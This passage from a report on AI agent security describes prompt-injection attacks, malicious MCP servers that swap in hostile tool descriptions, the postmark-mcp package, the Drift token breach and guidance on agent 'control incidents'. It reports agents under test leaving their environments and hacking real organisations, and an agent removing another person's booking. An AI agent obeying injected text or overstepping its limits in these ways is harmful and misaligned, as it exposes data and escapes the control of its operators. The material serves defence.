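Real attempts are not independent. An agent that has resisted one attack will probably resist a similar one, which makes the formula too pessimistic, but attackers also learn from their failures, which has the opposite effect. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published test results in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. The formula, which assumes independent attempts, overestimates the last two figures at about 38% and 99%.

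An operator can limit an attacker's attempts, for instance by restricting how many messages the agent accepts from one sender. It can also watch for failed tool calls, which David C says may reveal an attacker still refining his message. Neither measure helps much if the attacker has practised elsewhere. Many operators use the same few commercial models, so he can test his message on the same model through his own account and send the plumbing company only the finished version.

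### Input filters

The agencies ask developers to give the prompt a clear hierarchy of instructions, validate all inputs, and use filters that look for malicious instructions. David C agrees that marking outside text as data can make attacks harder, but he distrusts filters that block known phrases because an attacker can endlessly reword a request. He also warns buyers against any product whose vendor claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

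Experiments support his warning. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defences, including filters, special prompts and additional training. The inventors of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The results differ mainly because inventors often test a defence against a fixed collection of old attacks, whereas a real attacker changes his approach when the first one fails.

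A filter is still worth having if it is cheap, because it stops crude attacks and attackers who give up after one attempt. Having one should not be a reason to give the agent more access. When a vendor quotes a filter's success rate, the buyer should ask whether the testers knew how the filter worked and had time to adapt their attacks to it.

### The Model Context Protocol

Agents use tools through connectors, which developers used to write separately for each combination of agent and tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, defines a common message format, so a calendar supplier can write one connector for many agents. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code among the products that have adopted MCP.

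For the booking agent, the calendar connector would be an MCP server, a program that offers tools, and the software around the model would contain an MCP client:

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. The server answers with their names, their descriptions and the inputs they need.
2. The client's software adds this list to the model's context.
3. The model reads a customer's email and outputs a request to look up Thursday.
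4. The client sends the request to the server, which opens the calendar.
5. The server returns the result, and the software adds it to the context as well.

The server's author therefore gets text into the context twice, in steps 2 and 5. Step 2 happens before the model calls any of the server's tools, so a malicious server can attack an agent that never uses it.

NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance sheet released on 20 May, describes the protocol as the de facto standard for connecting AI services and says it spread faster than its security developed. The protocol leaves most protection to whoever implements it. Authorisation is optional, many implementations omit authentication, and logs are often minimal or missing. According to TechInformed, the specification states that the protocol cannot enforce consent or tool safety.

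According to the NSA, a server that a user has already approved can often gain new functions or access to new data without the user's knowledge. To demonstrate the risk, researchers connected a client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server of their own. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it after the second use. The new description led the client to fetch WhatsApp messages from the trusted server and disclose them. The same model read text from both servers, which were not connected to each other.

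Some clients look up tools by name in a public registry as well as among the operator's own programs. If an attacker publishes a tool under a name the operator already uses, the client may load the attacker's tool instead of the operator's.

The NSA recommends choosing actively maintained servers, reviewing their code, and running them locally where possible. Operators should limit each tool to the files and networks it needs, validate its inputs, and treat its outputs as untrusted. They should also keep tools for public data separate from tools for sensitive data. This separation would have prevented the WhatsApp attack, provided the operator had not connected an unfamiliar server to the client that handled private messages. The drawback is that people like assistants that can combine everything. The NSA also suggests security proxies that inspect MCP traffic, but cautions that few exist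 and that they are still immature.

Much of this advice is meant for organisations with developers and a security team. The plumbing company could start by opening the agent's settings, listing the connected servers and removing those nobody uses.

### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark, a service that sends emails for other companies' software, had put the code of its MCP server in a public repository. In September 2025, someone copied this code and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its server on npm before.

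The early versions of the Postmark-MCP package worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 contained one extra line of code, which added a hidden recipient to every email. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September. The security company Koi found the line and reported it on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*.

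The package could copy every message an agent sent through it, including invoices, internal memos and password resets. Someone who receives a copy of a password reset may be able to take over the account. The package also held the key the operator gave it for sending mail. Koi points out that such servers generally run with the same privileges as the assistant, so the package's author could have done considerably more than copy outgoing mail.

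The size of the damage is uncertain. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were affected and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. It counted about 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and treated each of these as a separate organisation. ThaiCERT puts all downloads before the package's removal at just over 1,643, and some downloads of any package come from automated systems. The first version appeared on 15 September, two days before the malicious one, although Koi describes a tool that had earned its users' trust over a long period. Koi sells protection against such packages and so has an interest in a dramatic account, but Postmark confirms the essential facts.

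The incident is a useful test of the agencies' controls because it involved no prompt injection. The following table compares their likely effect on the package with their effect on a malicious instruction in a customer's email:

| Control | postmark-mcp | Injected text in an email |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | No effect, since the malicious line was code | Stops some attacks |
| Neutral tool descriptions | No effect | No effect |
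| Allow list of tools from verified publishers | Stops it | Limits what the agent can call |
| Pinned version | Protects those who had approved a clean version | No effect |
| Separate roles for reading and sending | No effect, since the sending role needs the tool | Keeps the text away from the tools, if the handoff is strict |
| Human approval of each email | No effect, since the tool adds the recipient afterwards | Stops it if the reviewer notices |
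| Filter on outgoing connections | Probably no effect, since Postmark delivered the copies | Blocks transfers to unlisted sites |

The allow list would have been the best protection, because someone would have had to check that the package came from Postmark before adding it, and Postmark's documentation did not mention it. A list of tool names alone would have been useless, because the package had the name a user would expect.

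Pinning means that software keeps using one exact version until somebody approves another. The agencies recommend an allow list of tools and versions, but they also ask for third-party components to be up to date. Updating this package was dangerous. A company can follow both recommendations if a person reviews each update before the agent receives it, or at least waits before installing it. The malicious version was public for about eight days, so a company that waited two weeks before installing ordinary updates would have avoided it. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, and an attacker could try to disguise a malicious update as one.

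The author deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed kept forwarding mail until someone uninstalled them. Koi and Postmark both advised users to check their email logs for the extra recipient to see whether they were affected.

Other look-alike packages attack during installation. OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-postgres (npm)* records a 2026 package that imitated the official connector for the Postgres database, using its name without the publisher's prefix. Its installation script sent the computer's name and other details to an outside server. The server's address contains the word "canary", so this may have been someone's experiment. Because the script ran before any agent had called the tool, an allow list that controls only what the agent can call would not have stopped it. The operator also has to control what its staff can install.

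### How a bad tool spreads through several agents

The agencies' structural-risk scenario shows how a malicious tool can affect agents that never use it. At a larger plumbing firm with separate planning and retrieval agents, it might unfold like this:

1. The planning agent hands over an unclear task ("sort out the Miller job"). The other agents send it back, and the planner tries again. Fixed limits on the number of rounds would end this loop.
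2. The repeated calls overload the system, and some fail. The retrieval agent invents a customer address instead of reporting the failure, and the others accept it. Checking important facts against the customer list would reveal the error.
3. An agent looks for another way to find the address and chooses a malicious tool from outside. An allow list would prevent this choice.
4. The tool returns an address together with instructions for the model. Validating the tool's response would help, for example by accepting only a street, a number and a postcode.
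5. The agent passes the instructions to a colleague, which trusts messages from inside the system. The NSA's rule that each output counts as untrusted input for the next step applies here.
6. The second agent opens confidential documents that the first could not reach, and spreads false information as well. Narrow permissions for each agent would limit the loss.

The scenario is hypothetical, and few real incidents would need so many failures. A persuasive description could lead an agent to the same tool even without the overload in the first two steps. The allow list in step 3 is probably the easiest way to stop the attack. It fails if an approved tool becomes malicious, as postmark-mcp did, and the operator then depends on the defenses in the later steps.

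The agencies also suggest having redundant agents check one another's outputs. This would catch the invented address if one of the agents looked at the customer list, but it would do little about the injected instructions if all of them had read the tool's full response.

### Designs that limit what injected text can do

David C puts more trust in safeguards that do not rely on a model's judgement. He quotes a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to those of that person. The booking agent, while reading a stranger's email, could do only what the company lets strangers do, such as ask for a free slot. It could not cancel other people's visits, however the stranger worded the request.

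This is somewhat less convenient for the company. If a plumber falls ill and emails from his private account to cancel his visits, the agent has to treat him as a stranger too, because a sender's name is easy to forge. He would have to log in or ring the office.

Separate roles can achieve much the same. The agencies suggest names such as "Reader", "Orchestrator" and "Actuator". At the plumbing company, the Reader would read emails without access to any tools and fill in a form with the customer's name, address, preferred date and type of fault. Ordinary software would check that the date is a date and that the fault is on a fixed list. The Actuator would see only the form and make the booking. An injected message could still produce a wrong booking, but it could not reach the rest of the calendar. The form must not have a free-text remarks field that the Actuator reads, because the injection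 could travel through it. The Actuator would therefore miss useful details that customers write, such as "the same problem as in March, but please ring my sister first".

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a more general design in 2025. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the outside text but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. If an email address came from a stranger's message, the software can refuse to send a confidential file to that address.

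In a standard set of simulated office tasks, an agent with this design completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. This is a moderate loss in exchange for protection that does not depend on how clever the attacker's wording is. The drawbacks may be greater in practice, because someone has to write the rules about which data may go where, and rules that are too strict will send many harmless requests to a person for approval. The design also works poorly for open-ended requests such as "read this email and do what it asks", because the first model has to write the program without seeing the email. It does not prevent false content, so if a forged invoice states the wrong amount, the second model will report that amount.

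Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described several stricter designs in 2025. In the strictest, the model only selects from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results, so instructions hidden in tool outputs cannot reach it. The model then does little more than match a request in ordinary language to an action on the list. This would be enough to confirm a customer's appointment, but not to handle a dispute over a bill.

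For the plumbing company, separate roles with a strict form are probably the best compromise. Most bookings fit the form, and the agent can leave the others for the office staff.

### Attacks on a quota or a budget

Some attackers want only to exhaust an agent's resources. Providers usually charge for language models by the token (a word fragment, not an access token). In October 2026, CISA and the Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies published joint guidance on managing token use. gHale (2026) explains in *How to Manage SI Tokens* that the price depends on the length of both prompts and answers, which makes it harder to predict than a fixed fee per user.

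ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies describe two attacks. In a denial-of-tokens attack, someone uses up an organisation's token allowance or triggers its rate limits, so that legitimate users cannot get through. An attacker might do this by sending automated prompts to a public chatbot. In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker tries to drain the organisation's budget with complex queries or loops that make a model repeatedly process its own output.

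Agents are especially exposed because they reprocess earlier content at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the software sends the whole text to the model every time, a task with *n* steps uses 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 input tokens. Ten steps use 55,000 tokens and a hundred use about 5 million, so a loop that extends a ten-step task to a hundred steps makes its input about 92 times as expensive. Caching, which lets a model reuse input from earlier prompts, reduces the cost but doesn't remove the problem.

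A spending cap limits the bill an attacker can run up, but if it covers the whole account, he can stop the service by using up the budget. If the plumbing company caps its spending at $50 a day, an attacker can use up the $50 by nine in the morning and stop all bookings until midnight. Separate limits for each sender and each task work better. The May guidance similarly recommends rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks. Operators have to set these limits carefully because, as the NSA observes, such attacks can be hard to distinguish from a busy day.

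The October guidance also ranks uses of AI by priority. Cyber defence and incident response come first, followed by core business functions such as compliance. Routine tasks such as drafting emails come last, and the organisation can slow them down when demand is high. The agencies acknowledge that reserving capacity for the first group costs extra. This order makes sense for a government department, but a small firm may need a different one. The plumbing company gets its work by answering emails, so that task belongs at the top of its list.

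Organisations should also monitor their token use and set alerts for unusual activity, which the agencies say may indicate data extraction. Such alerts could reveal an agent that an attacker has told to read the entire customer archive. They would not have revealed postmark-mcp, because the package copied the emails with ordinary code that used no tokens.

To prepare for outages, the agencies suggest spreading work across several providers so that an organisation can switch when one fails or reaches its limit. A second provider usually means a different model, which may respond differently to the same instructions and the same injected text. The operator therefore has to test and approve the substitute in advance, or it will be running an unapproved agent during an attack. The agencies also advise critical infrastructure operators to keep manual procedures ready, and the plumbing company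 could do the same with a telephone and a paper diary.

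## Agent credentials: the Salesloft Drift breach of 2025

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials can use them without interacting with the agent. In August 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy data from hundreds of companies' accounts on Salesforce, a service for managing sales and customer records.

### How Drift got its access

Drift answers visitors on company websites. Salesloft, a maker of sales software, bought it in 2024. According to The Record, customers typically connect Drift to their Salesforce data to track their dealings with those visitors.

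The connection uses OAuth, a standard that lets one service act on a customer's account at another service without learning the password:

1. An administrator at the customer's company opens Drift's settings, logs in to Salesforce and authorises the connection.
2. Salesforce gives Drift an access token, which usually expires within hours, and a refresh token, which may work for months or until someone revokes it.
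3. Drift presents the access token whenever it reads or changes a record.
4. When the access token expires, Drift uses the refresh token to get a new one. Nobody has to log in again.

Each customer's connection had its own tokens, but Drift stored them in its Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment. An attacker who got into that environment could reach many companies' data without breaking into the companies themselves.

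### From a code repository to customer records

Salesloft hired the security firm Mandiant, which Google owns, to investigate. Its findings in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, together with Google's own account, give this sequence for 2025:

- 22 March to June: The attackers used Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service that stores source code. They downloaded code, added a guest user, set up automated workflows and explored the company's systems.
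- Date not published: They entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens.
- 8 to 18 August: They used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts.
- 9 August: With tokens for a separate product, Drift Email, they read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.
- 20 August: Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.
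- 5 September: Salesloft took Drift offline. It returned on 16 September.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers first counted the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in each company's data. They then exported large amounts of it and searched the copies for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases can contain such credentials because people sometimes paste a password or key into a request for help. The attackers deleted their query jobs afterwards, but the logs remained.

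At nearly every stage, the attackers used one set of credentials to get more. Mandiant found that they had used GitHub personal access tokens, which stand in for a developer's password, to look for secrets in Salesloft's code. CyberScoop noted that there was still no explanation in September of how they first got into the GitHub account.

The number of victims is uncertain. Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop that his team knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. That figure may include companies that lost nothing important. By early September, The Hacker News (2025) had counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact, which leaves out any that were affected but had not disclosed it.

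The damage also varied. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) reports that the company lost mostly business contact details, internal sales records and basic support case data. Elastic (2025), a software company, found its Salesforce data untouched but one email account exposed through Drift Email. Nobody had notified Elastic that it was affected. It knew it used Drift, so it checked and found the exposure itself.

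### Cutting off the access

Salesforce ended the theft of its customers' data on 20 August by refusing Drift's tokens. It did not have to change any employee's password or repair its own software, because the campaign did not exploit a flaw in the core Salesforce platform, according to Larsen and his colleagues.

Other connections stayed open longer. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens after confirming on 28 August that they had been stolen. Salesloft also replaced the client keys that Drift uses to identify itself to other services, which invalidated the remaining OAuth tokens. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with an API key, a fixed string that works until someone cancels it. Salesloft could not cancel those keys, so Clari/Salesloft told customers to cancel them at each service.

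Salesloft's first notice made this harder. Published on 20 August, it asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens. It also told customers without a Salesforce connection that the issue did not affect them. Customers who believed the notice lost eight days, until Larsen and colleagues advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

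### A breach that bypassed the model

None of the investigators reported a manipulated prompt, a poisoned dataset or an altered model. The attackers used stolen tokens to query Salesforce directly, bypassing Drift's model and any limits Drift's software placed on the model's actions. A prompt injection might have given an attacker some of the same access, but it would have had to get past both.

Most controls on an agent's text would therefore have been useless. An input filter would have had nothing to inspect. Attestation could have shown that Drift was running its approved code even while somebody else used its tokens from another computer. Logs of Drift's conversations would not have recorded the theft, although Salesforce's logs did.

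Salesloft attributed the campaign to the compromised GitHub account and denied that a weakness in Drift had caused it (SecurityWeek, 2025). That denial is too generous if "Drift" includes the systems that stored the tokens, because the attackers could copy the tokens from those systems and use them elsewhere. Mandiant also listed finding vulnerabilities in Drift's code among the remedial work, but did not specify whether the attackers had exploited any.

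### A permission checked only at start-up

In the May 2026 guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend several voluntary practices for agents' identities and credentials. They want a central decision on every request because an attacker could take over a component with broad access, as happens to the scheduling component in their support-ticket scenario.

Suppose the ticket agent starts at eight in the morning. Its software checks with an authorisation service that the agent may use the account-management functions, and stores the approval. At eleven, the attacker takes over the scheduling component and has the agent change the email address on a customer's account. The software checks the stored approval and makes the change. At half past eleven, the security team notices and withdraws the permission, but the agent keeps using the stored approval until someone restarts it.

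The stored answer is out of date, and it was too general from the start. At eight o'clock the service had no information about which customer, ticket or change the agent would handle later. If the software checked with the service again at eleven, the service could refuse the change because no open ticket requested a new email address. This works only if someone has written a rule that connects account changes to tickets.

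Drift's case was slightly different because Salesforce checked the token on each request, even though a customer's administrator had approved the connection once, perhaps years earlier. This is why revoking the token worked. But the check was inadequate because Salesforce accepted any valid token, regardless of who presented it or how many records they requested.

A stricter check could have used the sender's network address. Clari/Salesloft states that all genuine Drift traffic should come from a known set of addresses. Of the 20 addresses in Google's list of indicators, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The identity company Okta reported in September 2025 that attackers had tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed, because Okta accepted connections only from approved addresses.

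This measure has the best evidence of any that customers could have taken themselves. It is not foolproof, because attackers inside Drift's AWS environment might have been able to send queries from Drift's own addresses. In that case, a limit on records per request or per day would have helped. In one of the published queries, the attackers requested up to 10,000 support cases at once, which no single website conversation requires.

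The attackers' queries went to Salesforce without crossing the customer's network, so a company could have had an excellent central decision service for its own systems and still missed them. When a cloud provider holds the data, the provider must either decide whether to allow a query or let the customer's service decide.

### Short-lived tokens and the stolen refresh token

The agencies advise organisations to replace "static, long-lived secrets" with credentials that expire when the job is complete. Drift's access tokens may already have been short-lived, but the attackers also had the refresh tokens, which can be used to obtain new access tokens.

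If someone steals several credentials, the access lasts as long as the most durable of them, unless somebody revokes it first. With an access token that lasts one hour, the possibilities are:

| What the thief has | How long the access lasts |
|---|---|
| The access token only | Up to 1 hour |
| The access token and a refresh token that expires after a day | Up to 25 hours |
| The access token and a refresh token without an expiry date | Until someone revokes it |

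In the Salesforce thefts, the period in the last row was about 12 days, from 8 to 20 August. Shortening the access token's lifetime from an hour to five minutes would only have made the attackers renew it more often.

If the refresh tokens had expired daily, the theft would have been much shorter, provided the attackers could not get new tokens from Drift's systems. But an administrator at every customer would have had to log in each day to keep the chat agent connected. Few companies would accept a daily login, and long-lived refresh tokens exist to avoid it.

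Another option is to make each refresh token valid for a single use. Whenever Drift renews its access, it receives a new token and the old one stops working. If a thief has used the token first, Drift's next renewal fails, and the service can treat this second use as a sign of theft and cancel both copies. An agent that renews its access hourly would expose the thief within about an hour. This protection is weaker if the thief can keep reading the store where Drift saves its new tokens.

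Taken literally, the agencies' advice would require a more ambitious design, such as Salesforce issuing a separate credential for each conversation, limiting it to that visitor's record, and canceling it when the visitor leaves. A thief would then find only the credentials for conversations in progress. However, Drift would still need a lasting way to prove that it may request these credentials, and attackers would look for that instead.

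### Proving who is calling

The agencies also recommend that agents give fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call. In one common design, Salesforce would link each token to Drift's public key. Drift would sign every request with the matching private key, and Salesforce would reject any request that had the token but no valid signature.

Whether this would have stopped the theft depends on where Drift kept the private key. The attackers copied secrets from environment variables, the settings that a program reads when it starts, and could have copied a key stored there too. If the key had been in a hardware module that signs requests but never releases the key, they would have had to stay inside Drift's systems to use it. Mandiant dates the end of the intrusion to 5 September, the day Drift went offline, so the attackers may have had time to do this, but they would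 have been easier to detect and cut off there than on Tor.

The practice would also have to cover ordinary calls that read data, because the attackers mainly needed to read. The agencies limit it to privileged calls, and an operator might apply that term only to payments and deletions.

Least privilege would have reduced the loss without preventing the breach. A chat agent that books sales meetings needs access to contacts and perhaps open opportunities, but rarely to old support cases. A company that had withheld those cases from Drift would not have exposed any passwords in them.

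### Separate identities and an up-to-date registry

According to ASD's ACSC, developers should build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. Drift already had a weaker form of separate identity at Salesforce, the "Drift connection user", which Google told customers to check for unusual activity. This identity let investigators tell Drift's queries from employees' queries, and let Salesforce block Drift without locking out everyone else. It did not keep the attackers out, because anyone who held the token could use the identity.

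The agencies also want a registry of trusted agents. The operator should regularly compare it with the agents that are running and deny access to any agent or key not in it. Drift would have been in its customers' registries, so this rule would not have blocked the stolen tokens.

The registry would have been more useful after the theft. A company that had recorded every service connected to Drift could have revoked the credentials for all of them on 20 August without waiting to learn which ones the attackers had used. A company that had tried Drift in 2023 and forgotten about it might have found a live token for the unused agent and removed it before the attack.

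The same practice might have helped most at Salesloft itself. The attackers added a guest user and new workflows to its GitHub account in the spring, months before they stole from customers. Checking the account's users against a list of approved people each month could have revealed the guest. Mandiant reports that Salesloft no longer uses personal access tokens or outside collaborators for GitHub access.

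Standards for agent credentials are still developing. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and asked for comments on applying existing standards such as OAuth to them. The paper proposes a project and imposes no requirements.

### The OpenCode keys

A similar leak followed in October 2026, involving OpenCode, a widely used open-source agent for software developers. Its online Console lets a team share one account at a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026), the Console stores the team's API keys and adds them to requests, so individual members never see them.

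This is a sensible way to stop employees from copying keys into their own files, but it also puts many teams' keys in one place. On 17 October, OpenCode confirmed that an intruder had gained access the night before to an old system it was retiring, and might have obtained the keys. It said 1.4% of Console users were affected, but did not give the number of accounts or keys.

Three users reported unexplained charges of about $450, more than $700 and $1,700, according to Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées et des utilisateurs facturés*. OpenCode linked the intrusion to a large distillation attack, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, but did not confirm that the attackers had used the stolen keys for that purpose. Anthropic revoked the keys it considered compromised, and OpenAI restored credits to affected customers.

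A key deleted from the Console still worked until somebody revoked it at the provider. The same was true of the API keys of Drift's customers. The security firm Safeguard advised users to create new keys before revoking the old ones, and then to test whether the provider rejected the old ones. This order keeps an agent running but gives the thief more time to use the old key. The plumbing company can take bookings by phone for an hour, so it should revoke first.

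The agencies' practices would probably have helped more here than in the Drift case. A key that expired after a day would have been of little use, because there was no refresh token to renew it. A review of live systems and keys might have led OpenCode to empty the old system before retiring it. Spending limits on each key would at least have capped the bills.

### Reducing what an attacker can reach

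A company can protect its own tokens well and still depend on how its vendors protect theirs. The only credentials that a vendor cannot lose are those it never had. The leaders of the six Five Eyes agencies made a broader version of this point on 22 June 2026 in the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a three-page statement for boards and executives. They expect AI to transform attack and defence within months, and urge five actions:

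- limit unnecessary access and outside connections
- install security updates faster
- deal with systems that no longer receive support
- strengthen identity and access controls, and review permissions regularly
- prepare for incidents and test the plans

The leaders admit that none of this is new. The statement is an appeal without legal force and contains nothing specific about agents' tokens. Its most useful advice for someone connecting an agent is to question whether a system needs to be exposed at all.

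Five months later, in an alert of 30 November 2026 that MeriTalk quotes, CISA reported "numerous incidents" in which attackers themselves used agentic offensive frameworks, programs that use language models to automate parts of an attack. The targets included federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure, but CISA did not give the number of incidents. It found that these frameworks let attackers work faster and against more targets, but do not change their techniques or the flaws they look for.

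CISA recommends exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching the most dangerous flaws first, applying least privilege, segmenting networks and using phishing-resistant logins. The alert is advisory, though it refers to Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on security updates, which civilian federal agencies must follow. Better logins would not have stopped the Drift thefts, because a stolen token works without a login, but least privilege would have limited them.

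The FBI warned on 13 November that ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework, is particularly effective against neglected systems such as supplier portals and third-party integrations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), some attackers who used it gained privileged access in under three hours. In one case, a compromise involving customers of a cloud backup service allowed access to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts.

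The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon observed ARTEX agents whose operators used stolen AI keys to fund the search for more credentials. This period overlaps with the OpenCode leak, but the overlap alone does not show that the two are connected.

This speed makes quick revocation less reliable as a defence. Salesforce and Salesloft needed 12 days to cut off attackers who were exporting data in bulk. Even if a company did it in three hours, an automated attacker might already have taken the data. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline still takes an hour. He proposes "defensive minimalism", under which a company keeps a long-lived credential or vendor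 connection only if it can justify having it.

The plumbing company could apply this in an afternoon. Its mail and calendar accounts have a settings page that lists the outside applications with access. The employee in charge can remove those nobody uses, limit the booking agent to one calendar, and ask the agent's vendor where it stores the tokens and how quickly it can revoke them.

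## The US practices of October 2026 for incidents caused by agents

People misused an agent's credentials in the Drift breach, but in the summer of 2026 agents themselves broke into systems. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had left test environments and hacked real organisations. Agents under test reached Hugging Face and an Australian Medicare portal, among other outside targets.

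On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents caused by agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, but the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA described the scope more narrowly, singling out "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards" and other high-risk systems that are not public.

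The plumbing company's booking agent is a very different kind of system, but a small operator could still use many of the practices, because they are ordinary security measures. The Five Eyes guidance of May was an earlier government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agents, although *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a National Law Review article by a lawyer on a task force of NIST's AI consortium, calls the US document the first. The new element in the US document is its attention to harm that an agent causes when nobody has attacked it.

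### What counts as a control incident

In an "SI control incident", one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to limit the task or keep people in charge of it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. An event can count as an incident even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

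US law defines a cyber incident as an event that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that violates the law or security policies. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish cyber incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which an AI system is the source. Earlier US work concentrated on AI as a target. SecurityWeek describes a CISA exercise with more than 50 AI experts on incidents that endanger an AI system or the systems and data connected with it.

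One event can belong to both categories. If an agent under test breaks into another company's server, the laboratory has a control incident and the other company has a cyber incident. But a control incident need not involve a breach of computer security. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders and making payments without authorisation.

Applied to the plumbing company, the definitions give roughly these results:

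| Event | Control incident? | Cyber incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the agent's calendar token | No | Yes |
| A customer's email contains an injected instruction, and the agent cancels a week of visits | No, because an adversary directed it | Yes |
| The agent cancels the same visits unprompted, to resolve a double booking | Yes | Arguably |
| The agent orders a $3,000 boiler that nobody asked for | Yes | Probably not |
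| The agent tries to order the boiler, but a payment limit stops it | A near-miss | Probably not |

The word "significant" is open to interpretation. The agencies advise organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list incident severity scores among the areas for future work. Until a common scale exists, one laboratory may record fifty incidents and another five for the same conduct, so their figures will not be comparable.

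The definition also refers only to limits that the operator imposed. In the Australian gym case, Andrew was the operator, and his agent removed another customer from a waiting list. This counts as a control incident only if Andrew had implicitly forbidden the agent to interfere with other people's bookings. Most people would assume he had, but an operator who wants to avoid reporting an incident could argue otherwise.

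### Which practices suit an ordinary operator

The agencies arrange the ten practices in five stages. A rough division between measures that any operator could take and those that only a laboratory could take looks like this:

| Stage and practice | An ordinary operator could | Only a laboratory could |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare: 1. Technical controls | Narrow the agent's access and list its permitted connections | Block ways of copying an unreleased model |
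| Prepare: 2. Staff readiness | Hold drills and publish a contact address | Have outsiders assess its training and test environments |
| Detect: 3. Monitoring | Log the agent's actions and set decoys | Follow a model's reasoning throughout training |
| Detect: 4. Securing monitors | Keep logs out of the agent's reach | Test monitors against unreleased models |
| Respond: 5. Evidence | Keep logs, settings and the model's version number | Keep intermediate versions from a training run |
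| Respond: 6. Shutdown | Stop the agent and revoke credentials | Halt a training run |
| Recover: 7. Containment | Reinstall a clean version and test the controls | Change training without teaching concealment |
| Report: 8. Affected parties | Tell customers and other services | Share transcripts of its tests |
| Report: 9. Government | Report incidents as the law requires | Report near-misses with unreleased models |
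| Report: 10. The public | Publish a notice | Explain a failure to other laboratories |

### Preparing for an agent that finds the gaps

Much of the preparation repeats the May guidance: least privilege, a strict allow list for network connections, and a way to stop the agent quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA go further and advise organisations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". For example, an agent that searches a whole server for a way to finish a stalled task may find and use a shared password in an old file that employees never look for. The gym case suggests that this expectation is reasonable outside laboratories too.

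The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, an environment that the organisation deletes after each task so that an agent cannot leave files or programs behind for a later agent to use. A vendor could offer this to small customers fairly easily, since the booking agent needs to keep only its notes and the calendar. Laboratories should watch especially for channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring. An operator that uses a closed model holds no weights for an agent to copy, but it can prevent the agent from starting further agents at the operator's expense.

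Clear instructions about the task and its limits take little effort to write and may prevent some mistakes. They also help after an incident, because an operator that never told its agent whether it could cancel visits will find it hard to decide whether a cancellation was uninstructed.

Before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, the organisation should assess the risks and start only if its leadership is satisfied with them. One assessment can cover several runs. At the plumbing company, the leadership is the owner, who could reasonably spend half an hour listing what the agent can reach and what would happen if it misused each item.

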